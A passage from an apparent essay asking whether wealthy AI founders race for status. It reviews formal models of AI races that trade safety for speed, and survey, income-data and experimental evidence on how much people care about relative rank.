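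For founders, the early stage of the thought experiment, when one person owns the only machine, matters more than the later stage, when everyone has one. The thought experiment reaches the later stage by supposing that the machine can copy itself or that a benevolent government gives one to every citizen. But the owner of the only machine might refuse to share it, and until others had one, that owner would have an enormous advantage over everyone else in both power and wealth.

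### What money would buy after human-level AI

People who discuss AI on internet forums often claim that money will not matter once machines can do all human work. Many mean that there is little point in saving for that time. If humans keep control of AI and its benefits reach everyone, selfish wants for food, housing and comfort will soon be met. Moving from a cheap flat to a good house makes a real difference to someone's life now, but owning a whole planet would be hardly any better than owning half of one.

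Others, including Forethought, reply that some wants grow with the resources available. Someone may want to outdo a rival, for example, or to shape how society develops. One list of things that will never be abundant includes status, physical space, energy, security and health. Health probably doesn't belong there, since keeping one person well should take a steady amount of resources, but status clearly does. One contributor imagined future billionaires competing, as in a potlatch, to throw the most galaxies into a black hole.

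A third view is that money will matter more than ever. Today it is hard to turn money into results because talented people are difficult to identify and often care about things other than pay. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin, yet SpaceX started two years later and overtook it. (Whether SpaceX ever had less money to work with is disputed.) AI workers would remove this hiring problem because anyone who could pay for the computing power could have copies of the best ones. People with talent but no money would lose their usual way of rising, and those on top at the time might stay there. Sceptics answer that Roman emperors and Gilded Age industrialists also seemed permanent, and that property rights might not survive such an upheaval.

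A founder who expects abundance has little reason to pursue wealth in order to consume more, since the cures and comforts would arrive whichever company succeeded, provided that its AI was safe and its benefits were widely shared. That supports the satiation argument's premise that more wealth adds little. It also makes wealth a poor explanation for racing to be first, which undermines the premise that these leaders want wealth. Abundance would not satisfy a wish for rank. If positions froze after the change, a founder would have even more reason to compete now, because first place would last longer and could not be won later. A founder who wanted a large say in the future might still seek wealth, but as a means to power.

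### Separate ladders

Vlad Tarko, a political economist, argues in *Polycentric status contests* (2026) that markets encourage people to compete in different status contests, so that more of them might come first in one. Tarko agrees that zero-sum contests become more prominent as societies get richer, but sorts positional goods into types to explain why competing for some does more harm than competing for others. In Tarko's model, when the price of a positional good rises, people supply alternatives. Markets therefore tend to break up the worst kinds into competing hierarchies, make some positional goods disappear, and turn the most damaging status contests into more useful contests for prestige. Governments, by contrast, often support hierarchies that have a monopoly.

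Tarko's model is one of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win an existing prize instead of creating something new. A simpler textbook contest shows why splitting a hierarchy can help. Ten equally able people compete for a prize worth 100, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance at the prize, so the average gain is 1. With two prizes worth 50 and five people competing for each, everyone spends 8 and gains 2 on average. Someone who could leave the original contest and start a new hierarchy without rivals would be better off even if its top place were worth only 2.

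But the value of a top place depends partly on other people. The writer Will Wilkinson argues that cultural fragmentation frees people from zero-sum conflict because surfers, for example, do not compete with people in other subcultures. PopMatters' *Against the case against zero-sum positionality* replies that other people decide which contests count. Someone with an unrivalled knowledge of Bob Dylan's albums is still "king of an insignificant hill" if hardly anyone cares about them. Willemyns's *At least you're likable* discusses the opposite extreme, a television drama in which everyone competes in one overall ranking. It argues that a world where human presence is the scarce good need not be like that.

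More status hierarchies do not guarantee peace either. The Murphy Institute's staff profile of Vlad Tarko describes the same paper as being about status competition that leads to "the proliferation of conflicting groups". In *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024), people can gain status by producing wealth or by fighting over wealth that already exists. How they respond when status becomes more important depends on the number of contestants, how secure property is, and how much productive work they give up by fighting.

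AI founders can already gain status outside the AI race. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting the structures of proteins, and he keeps that honor even if a rival builds a better chatbot. Founders can also start new companies, as Anthropic's did after leaving OpenAI. This creates more leadership posts, but it also adds a competitor for the same first place in the race to transformative AI. In the textbook model of a contest, going from three equal competitors to six cuts each one's average net gain from a ninth of the prize to a thirty-sixth.

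Transformative AI could also merge status hierarchies that are now separate. A company whose AI could do most research might soon lead in drug discovery, chip design and weapons as well. Whoever led one of those fields would then stay first only until the winner of the AI race entered it, so competing in a smaller field would not be a lasting way to avoid that race. This depends on the winner keeping its lead. If other companies soon had equally good systems, as we might expect from Paul Christiano's argument about how technology spreads, different companies could still come first in different fields. A single national AI project would make the hierarchies more likely to merge, since it would be one hierarchy with a monopoly and government backing.

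Contests for admiration would probably stay more separate than contests for power. People still follow human chess players, although computers have played better for decades, and the experiments by Imas and Mandel suggest that people may give an owner less credit for what AI has made. A founder who mainly wants admiration could therefore be content to lead one field among many. A founder who wants power and expects a single winner to dominate every field has little reason to settle for leading one, even if that expectation is wrong.

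## Models of a race in which rivals care who wins

A founder who will accept only first place is in a winner-take-all contest, in which first place gets nearly all of the reward. Economists often model such a contest as an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays. The bids stand for money, staff time, computing power and anything else contestants use up trying to win. An all-pay auction is harsher than the textbook contest described earlier, in which someone who did a tenth of the spending had a tenth of the chance of winning.

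Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them. Neither can settle on a fixed bid. If one planned to spend 60, the other would spend 61 and win. If one planned to spend 100, the other would spend nothing, and a bid of 1 would have been enough. In equilibrium, each company picks its bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. Against such a rival, a bid of 30 wins 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, which is what it costs. The same is true of every other bid up to 100, so neither company can gain by changing its plan. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize, and neither gains on average from competing.

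The value of the prize includes the satisfaction of winning. If first place were worth 20 to each founder in money and another 80 in satisfaction, the two would spend 100 between them, five times what they would spend for the money alone. But spending is this high only when both founders value winning highly. If the prize were worth 100 to one and only 50 to the other, the first would never need to spend more than 50, and total spending would average 37.5.

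### Contests where the only prize is rank

In *Contests for Status*, Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) studied contests with no money at stake. Contestants differ in ability, which makes effort easier, and each knows only their own ability. An organiser sorts them into ranks according to their effort, and each contestant values a rank at the number of people in lower ranks minus the number in higher ones. These values always add up to zero across contestants, so the organiser cannot increase total status, but can choose how many ranks to have and how many people to put in each to get the most effort.

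With ten contestants and a single winner, the winner's rank is worth 9 and everyone else's is worth −1, so winning is worth 10 more than losing. If abilities are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, the effort of competing lowers the contestants' combined payoff by 9. As in the all-pay auction, they use up nearly the whole value of the prize, although here the organiser spends nothing to provide it.

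Moldovanu and colleagues found that the top rank should always hold exactly one person. Splitting a shared top rank makes some people try less, because they can no longer expect to reach the top, but the most able increase their effort by more than enough to make up for it. Below the top, everyone should have a separate rank if able people are fairly common, but should share a single rank if outstanding ability is rare enough. Many mediocre contestants then have a reasonable chance of the one big prize, and the rare outstanding contestant, who faces little competition, needs a large reward to make an effort.

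The formal condition for separate ranks is that the higher the level of ability, the larger the proportion of people reaching it who get no further. Even when this holds, the best scheme with just two ranks produces at least half as much effort as the best scheme overall, and about three-quarters as much if abilities are spread evenly.

Investors, journalists and benchmark tables all help to create the ranks in the AI race, though nobody designed them. The model suggests that a lone first place can be a strong incentive even for people who don't need the money, and that someone in fifth place may work hard to come fourth. But effort in this model harms nobody else, whereas an AI company might get ahead by dropping precautions that protect other people.

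### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed, and many later papers on AI races build on its model. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

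A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe success than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 rates a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the trailing team lets the leader win with safety s, its average payoff is (1 − e)s. It could instead cut its own safety to just below s − D and win, for an average payoff of almost s − D. It will do so if

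s − D > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. The trailing team never wins in this equilibrium, but its willingness to skip precautions forces the leader to skip some too.

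Armstrong and colleagues did not consider enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. With two teams, raising enmity above 1 would change nothing, because a leader with safety of D cannot lose even to a rival that takes no precautions.

The model does not include wealth. Leaders who had all they wanted and did not care who succeeded would have an enmity of 0 and would not race. The satiation argument is therefore reassuring about this kind of race only if being rich makes enmity low.

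### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the chance of disaster under three assumptions: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. When μ is 1, meaning that the whole range of capability matters as much as the whole range of safety, their formulas give the following results.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
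|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every case in the table, lower enmity reduces the danger, and teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows nothing always chooses the same level of safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more risks if the runner-up is close. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity and on μ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if teams know nothing, 33% if they know only their own capability, and 42% if they know everyone's.

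Extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public or completely unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than precautions. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be weak enough to take risks.

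*Racing to the Precipice* models a single decision, so its finding about information is fragile. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper that compares the same three conditions, notes that a team that overestimates its rival may overinvest in capability. It also cites work in which a team that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes close to reversing the result that knowing a rival's capability is dangerous, which holds when firms make one irreversible choice. Its two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, so each can slow down on condition that the other does. Knowing a rival's capability is useful here because it lets each firm watch for cheating. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. The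 longer it can hide its progress, the harder it is to sustain restraint. AI companies make many decisions over several years, so the model with repeated choices is probably the better guide to them.

### Two reasons to mind a rival's success

Enmity can come from a wish to be first or from a belief that the rival would use AI badly. Suppose one founder thinks a rival's AI would do the world as much good as their own, but hates coming second so much that they value the rival's success half as much as winning. Another founder does not care about rank, but expects the rival to use AI to dominate other people, and so also values the rival's success half as much as winning. Both have an enmity of 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, both choose a safety level of 0.4, and they make the same choices in every other situation the model covers. An observer could therefore infer from their conduct in the race how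 much they minded losing, but not whether they minded because of rank or because of what the rival would do with AI.

The belief has to be about how the rival would use an AI that worked as intended. A founder who only thinks a rival is careless is worried about disaster, which the model counts separately. Money could also contribute to enmity, but it should contribute little among people who are already very rich if the satiation argument is right about wealth.

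The model leaves out the choice that would distinguish the two founders. If a rival with excellent values and strict outside supervision were about to win, the founder who feared misuse should be content, but the one who wanted to be first would still mind. Someone may have both motives, and wanting to win may make it easier to think badly of the competition.

The difference affects which remedies would work. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Trust and common aims should reassure a founder who fears misuse. They would do much less for a founder who wants to be first, and even a merger would leave open who leads the joint project.

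### What second place is worth

Recent models give the loser a wider range of outcomes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize, though each also has a stake of its own that it keeps if there is no catastrophe. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the main scenario, the prize is worth three times one company's stake and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The chance falls to 49% if the prize is worth one stake and rises to 81% if it is worth nine, stopping there only because the companies have no more computing power to move into research.

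Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at an assumed speed, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. How much the prize matters also depends on these assumptions. Companies race partly because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others, and they would ignore it even without a prize. On average, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the extra risk from racing in the main scenario, but 44% if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%.

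In this model, a founder's wish to be first would act like a larger prize, but a founder without that wish could not lower the risk of catastrophe much alone. When one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slow down.

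*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe does harm C. A catastrophe can therefore be worse than total defeat, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*. The winner's AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced, and no chance if the winner paused.

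For two equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make a mutual pause stable if C is at least 1.6 when the loser gets nothing, or at least 0.8 when the loser gets 0.3. But a mutual race is also stable until C reaches about 8.9 in the first case and 5.9 in the second, because a state whose rival is racing has reason to race as well. Between these limits, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that also separates the payoffs of winning, losing and doom, similarly concludes that under some plausible assumptions each side would rather hold back if the other does, but act if the other will.

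Roussel and colleagues use W to cover hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly winning brings military advantage. Like enmity, W combines quite different reasons for caring about losing.

A milder defeat can make restraint harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a model in which defeat by a rival state is as bad as a catastrophe. The paper notes as a limitation that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that accounting for this could make breaking an agreement more tempting. A state that breaks the agreement starts a race it might lose, and it has less to fear if losing is bearable.

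Stronger rivalry can also make restraint possible where it was not before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Keeping capability in step with safety can be an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing can be an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

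Suppose α is 2, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.5. If β is 0.5, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. If β is 1.5, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. When both firms race, each firm's progress cancels most of the other's gain, so they lose less by slowing down together. Each firm still needs some reason to expect restraint from the other. But a founder who badly wants to stay ahead could have good reason to accept a binding agreement that slows everyone equally, since it would protect the founder's place.

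### Racing without a wish to be first

In some models, contestants race even though they would prefer that nobody did. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each additional firm shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

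The same article applies this to AI company leaders who warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. The model explains their behaviour without assuming a strong wish for rank, though it does assume that being first is very valuable to the firms. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, addresses a similar puzzle about the United States and China. Standard investment theory predicts that investors wait when uncertainty is high, yet both countries are speeding up. Tan explains this with a model in which each country fears that the other will move first, and faster development makes failure more damaging.

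Coming second can also have advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that the gains from moving first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. This offers a way to look for a desire to be first, because a founder who wants profit should sometimes be glad to let someone else take the early risks, while one who wants the honour of being first gains nothing by waiting.

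In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

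In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice just after their opponent did. They also tended to make more unsafe choices when behind than when ahead, though this effect was less consistent. The pattern fits the idea that challengers take risks that secure leaders avoid. But falling behind also made players less likely to win the race and its reward, so the experiment, like enmity, cannot separate a dislike of being second from an interest in the prize.

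## Surveys and income data on relative position

Surveys can help isolate a dislike of being second, because researchers can compare people with the same income but different positions relative to others.

### Choosing between two worlds

The most direct method is to ask people what they would give up to be ahead. For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed about 250 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first.

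Choosing the $50,000 implies quite a strong concern with relative income. Suppose someone's utility is the logarithm of their own income, plus θ times the logarithm of their income divided by other people's. Choosing $100,000 instead would double their income but take it from twice other people's to half, a fourfold drop in relative income, so they would choose $50,000 only if θ were more than 0.5. In the simplest model from Brekke and colleagues, which gives equal weight to consumption and status, everyone would choose $50,000.

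How much respondents cared about relative position depended on the good. According to *Mea Culpa*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that collects results from these surveys, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the 1998 study, and vacation time was the least positional. In a 2005 survey, Solnick and Hemenway found health and safety among the least positional. This variation suggests that respondents didn't simply like the sound of having more than others, because then they would have answered every question the same way.

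However, respondents who chose the lower salary did not have to live on it. Some may also have doubted that prices would really stay the same if everyone else were so much richer. And because there were only two options, the answers don't show whether people wanted twice as much as others or only slightly more. Solnick's later research suggests that many want only slightly more. According to the University of Vermont, it found that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses".

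### Neighbours and rankings

In surveys of life satisfaction, researchers ask people how happy or satisfied they are, without posing hypothetical choices or mentioning anyone else. They then compare the answers with what the respondents and other people earn.

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' survey answers about their happiness to average earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about as large a fall in happiness as an equal cut in a person's own income, and the link was stronger for people who socialised more with their neighbours. The same people were surveyed again years later, so Luttmer could check whether unhappy people tended to move to rich areas, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

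However, Perez-Truglia (2019) points out in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that prices tend to be higher where people earn more, so the same income buys less. This could make people with rich neighbours less happy even if they never compared themselves with anyone.

A lottery provides a cleaner test because it makes some neighbours richer by chance. The Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode at random and pays everyone there who bought a ticket. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) cites research by Peter Kuhn and others, which found that winners' neighbours did not become less happy. But it also found that non-entrants living next door to winners owned more cars than other non-entrants. People may therefore react to someone else's good fortune without reporting that they feel worse, so reported satisfaction is an imperfect guide to their behaviour.

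Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, tested whether people respond to the average income around them or to the number of people who earn more than they do. They used seven years of a British household survey, in which about 12,000 adults gave 86,679 ratings of their life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. They adjusted incomes for regional living costs, which makes neighbourhoods easier to compare. They measured rank as the share of other people who earned less, from 0 for the lowest earner to 1 for the highest.

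The highest earners were 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than the lowest. (About two-thirds of people are usually within one standard deviation of the average.) When Boyce and colleagues analyzed rank and the logarithm of income together, rank predicted satisfaction as strongly as before, while income no longer predicted it. Rank and income are hard to separate in a whole population, because anyone who earns more also ranks higher. They therefore also ranked people among others of the same age, in the same region, or of the same sex and level of education, so that two people on the same salary could have different ranks. Rank still predicted satisfaction better than either people's own income or the average income of their group.

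This is weaker support for rank than it may seem. Together with factors such as age and health, rank explained 8.38% of the variation in satisfaction, while income with the same factors explained 8.26%. High earners may also differ from low earners in lasting ways that the survey did not measure, such as temperament. To remove these differences, Boyce and colleagues compared each person's answers across years. The effect of going from the bottom to the top then fell by about four-fifths, to 0.06 standard deviations. It was still statistically significant, and the effect of income was not.

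Boyce and colleagues also tested whether people pay more attention to those above them. The best fit came from counting each person above 1.75 times as heavily as each person below. Their formula then simplifies to

R = b / (b + 1.75a)

where R is how high someone feels they rank, b is the number of people below them and a is the number above. It gives the following values for a group of five.

| Place among five | R if people above and below count equally | R if people above count 1.75 times |
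|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 |

Every step up is worth the same with equal weights, but with the heavier weight, moving from second to first adds 0.37, more than twice as much as moving from fifth to fourth. Under this condition, people near the top in Robson's model can want to gamble. Even so, on the estimates from Boyce and colleagues, being first instead of second among five would add only about 0.15 standard deviations of satisfaction. They estimated the weight from ranks in the whole national sample, where a single place makes almost no difference, so applying it to five people is very speculative.

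A larger international study supports the focus on rank. In the Wellbeing Research Centre's *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide but social capital can buffer its effects*, people of higher income rank rate their lives almost one point higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than people of lower rank. That is roughly twice the gap between unemployed people and those in full-time work. The researchers also tested whether people respond to how many others earn more or to how much more they earn. In 80% of countries, the model with only rank fitted best. Income rank mattered less to people with strong social support and more in materialistic societies.

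If founders resembled these respondents, a narrow lead would satisfy them about as well as a wide one. That would count against applying Roussanov's model to them.

In a 2025 meta-analysis of 168 studies with about 11.4 million participants, Nicolas Sommet and colleagues found that people in more unequal areas did not report lower wellbeing. The abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* (2025). This finding is consistent with people caring about their income rank, because a ranking has the same places whether incomes are close together or far apart. As Boyce and colleagues observe, if only rank mattered, changing the distribution of income could not change the total satisfaction that people get from it.

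### Learning what other people earn

Cases where people suddenly learned what others earned provide better evidence about cause and effect. Their own income stayed the same, so any change in how they felt must have come from the new information or from something else that happened at the same time.

In March 2008, the *Sacramento Bee* launched a website where anyone could look up the pay of California state employees. Card and colleagues emailed randomly chosen staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about it. A few days later, they surveyed everyone on the campuses about their jobs. About 20% replied, and the main analysis covers 6,411 people, who earned about $67,000 on average.

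The email raised the share of staff who had used the website from 19% to almost half. Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who got the email were a tenth of a standard deviation less satisfied than those who did not. They were also 4.3 percentage points more likely to say they were very likely to look for a new job, an increase of about a fifth. The email had no significant effect on either measure among people who earned more than the median. Rank in the department predicted the response better than the size of the pay gap did.

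These figures probably understate the effect on people who looked up their colleagues' pay, because the email led only about 28% of its recipients to visit the site. If the email affected only those visitors, their satisfaction fell by about 3.6 times as much. But people who care more about relative pay were probably more likely to look, so the larger figure may not apply to everyone.

The email mentioned pay inequality, which could have annoyed lower-paid staff whatever they found on the website. To check this, Card and colleagues sent some people a similar email about a site that listed only the pay of top administrators. That email had no significant effect on lower-paid staff.

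A harder problem is that colleagues' pay is also information about one's own prospects. Someone who finds that similar colleagues earn more might expect a raise, which should make lower-paid staff more satisfied. The opposite happened, but Card and colleagues do not completely rule out a role for expected raises, because people might expect to earn more in the long run and yet be unhappy about having to bargain for it. Their measure of satisfaction also included a question about whether pay was fair. Some staff may have minded unfair treatment more than low rank, and would not have minded a lower rank they thought they deserved.

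Norway's tax records have been public since the nineteenth century, but until 2001 people had to visit an office to see them. In autumn 2001, newspapers put the records online. Perez-Truglia compared 48,570 survey answers from before and after the change. From 1985 to 2000, Norwegians with the highest incomes were 0.311 standard deviations happier than those with the lowest. From 2001 to 2013 the gap was 0.401, an increase of 29%. The gap in life satisfaction rose by 21%, although the survey had only one year of data on that question from before the change.

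Perez-Truglia made two more comparisons to test whether something else had widened the gap in 2001. The happiness gap grew only among people whose age, education and other characteristics made them likely to have internet access. In Germany, where tax records did not go online, the link between income and life satisfaction hardly changed. Average happiness in Norway did not change significantly, which suggests that richer people gained about as much happiness as poorer people lost.

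Norwegians mostly used the public tax records to look up people they knew. Among users in a 2007 survey, 61% had searched for close relatives and 42% for friends, but only 18% for celebrities. One app ranked a user's Facebook friends by income. Starting in 2014, people could see who had looked them up, and searches fell by 88%.

Information about career prospects is a less plausible explanation here than in California. Only 26% of users had looked up colleagues, and the records combined salaries with investment income and benefits, so they were little help in negotiating pay.

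Perez-Truglia also used the change to estimate how much of the gap comes from comparisons. The 0.09 standard deviations added after 2001 are 22% of the total gap of 0.401. This is a lower bound, because people must have made some comparisons before the records went online. However, most people probably answered the survey in the autumn, when interest in the new tax lists was highest, so the effect may have been smaller in the rest of the year.

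In California, learning about pay hurt people near the bottom without helping those near the top, but richer people in Norway seem to have benefited. This may be because the Norwegian change also let everyone else see who was rich. California's website was public whether or not an employee got the email, so the experiment changed only what that employee knew. Perez-Truglia found that Norwegians' beliefs about their own rank became more accurate after 2001, but the link between actual and perceived rank strengthened by only 8.5%, much less than the link between income and happiness did. The rest of the effect may have come partly from other people's opinions, which would mean that some of the apparent wish for rank is a wish for status.

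### From households to founders worth billions

None of these samples provides direct evidence about founders worth billions. A household survey is unlikely to include even one billionaire, and one would be too few to estimate an effect. When the British results came out, Chris Boyce nevertheless said that earning a million pounds a year appears not to be enough to make people happy if they know their friends all earn two million (Medical Xpress, 2010). The data do not show this, because almost nobody in the sample could have earned that much.

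The formula from Boyce and colleagues can even support the satiation argument. Someone with $4 billion already ranks above almost everyone in the country, so another billion would barely raise their national rank. But the same person could be last among five founders and have a lot of rank to gain. As in Roussanov's model, how much rank they could gain depends on their reference group, meaning the people they compare themselves with.

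There is fairly good evidence, from what people do as well as what they say, that they choose small and familiar reference groups. Among the Californian staff questioned in Los Angeles, 87% of those whom the email led to the website looked up colleagues in their own department. Norwegians looked up their relatives and friends. *Relative Income and Subjective Well-being*, which analysed large surveys in the United States and worldwide, found larger effects when it compared people with others of similar demographic backgrounds than with others in the same area. Founders are therefore unlikely to compare themselves mainly with the general public. They may well compare themselves with each other, but they could also use old friends, scientists or historical figures.

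Professional athletes resemble founders more than most survey respondents do, since they are well paid and compete in small groups. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that players performed worse as their pay fell further below average, and that the effect was stronger in high-performing teams. This suggests that people still compare their pay with others' when they are well paid. But a team may pay a player less because it expects him to perform worse, and the study measured performance, not willingness to take risks. If founders reacted the same way, those who fell behind would do worse work instead of trying harder to catch up.

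Studies of people with ordinary incomes give conflicting results, so we need separate evidence on how much the very rich care about rank. In the 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway, richer respondents were about as likely as poorer ones to choose being ahead of others, which is some evidence that the wish for rank does not fade as people get richer. *On relative income and life satisfaction*, a study of 101 countries, found that relative income matters less in rich countries than in poor ones, and absolute income matters more. This contradicts Hirsch's view that growth makes position more important, although differences between countries need not match differences between rich and poor people within one country.

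The studies also conflict on how much first place matters. Boyce and colleagues found that people give extra weight to those above them, which makes the step from second to first the largest of all. In California, almost all of the effect was in the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and people just below the median hardly reacted. If founders responded like the Californian staff, a founder in fifth place would be unhappy, but one in second might not mind much.

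The British estimates also give a rough check on the bonus of 5 units for first place in the earlier gamble between $1 trillion and $1 billion. When Boyce and colleagues compared the same people across years, moving from the bottom to the top of the ranking had three times the effect of raising the logarithm of income by one. On this scale, the whole ranking is worth 3 units, the same as a twentyfold increase in income. Suppose five founders each have $100 billion, every place is an equal step, and a founder whose gamble fails drops to last.

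| Founder's position | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Does not care about rank | 67% |
| Fifth of five | 46% |
| Second of five | 69% |

The founder in last place becomes much more willing to gamble, but the one in second place, who already has most of the available rank, becomes slightly more cautious. A founder in close second would want to gamble only if first place were worth far more than second, and these surveys do not show that it is. The value of 3 units is very uncertain because the effect of income in that comparison was too small to distinguish from zero.

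Founders may also differ from the average respondent in ways that adjusting for income cannot capture. They chose to enter this contest, and they compete over technology and reputation more than salary. Even an accurate estimate of how much ordinary people care about income rank could therefore be far too low for a founder who has spent years trying to be first, or too high for one who is indifferent to money. Satisfaction surveys also do not show whether the desire for status fades once someone has it, or how much risk people will accept to get it. Experiments can test both more directly, and company records show what chief executives have done.

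## Experiments on status, rivalry and risk

If the desire for status fades once people have plenty of it, the satiation argument applies to status as well as money, and famous founders have little reason to take risks for more admiration. Psychologists have tested this by making people feel respected and then asking how much they want respect. Others have ranked people or matched them with rivals to see how hard they work, how much they gamble and whether they cheat. Most of the subjects were students, employees or online workers, and the stakes were usually a few dollars or a flattering score. The results are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size among founders.

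### Four tests for a fundamental motive

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and other fields to find out whether the desire for status is a basic part of human psychology or only a preference. They set four tests and concluded that the desire passes all of them.

| A fundamental motive should | An example of the evidence |
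|---|---|
| Affect long-term wellbeing and health | Among more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected were happier |
| Lead to many kinds of behaviour | In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten would give up a raise for a job title with higher status |
| Not derive from another motive | Status still predicted wellbeing and self-esteem after researchers allowed for how well liked people were |
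| Appear in all sorts of people | In nine countries, people higher up in an organisation were more satisfied |

Some of the best evidence for the first test comes from *The Local-Ladder Effect* (2012), by Cameron Anderson, Michael Kraus and colleagues. They measured people's standing in their own groups, such as friends, workplaces and neighbourhoods, using both their own ratings and those of other members. Someone whose status was one standard deviation higher had, on average, about 0.45 standard deviations more wellbeing. In the British survey described earlier, the whole distance from the lowest earner to the highest corresponded to a difference of only 0.29.

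That correlation could arise because cheerful people are easier to admire, so the 2012 paper also included an experiment. Some participants imagined talking to a highly respected member of a group that mattered to them, and others imagined talking to someone with little respect. This changed how they saw their own status. Those who felt higher in status reported more wellbeing, although they felt no more accepted than the others. The researchers also followed business students into their first jobs after graduation and found that the students' happiness rose or fell with their status.

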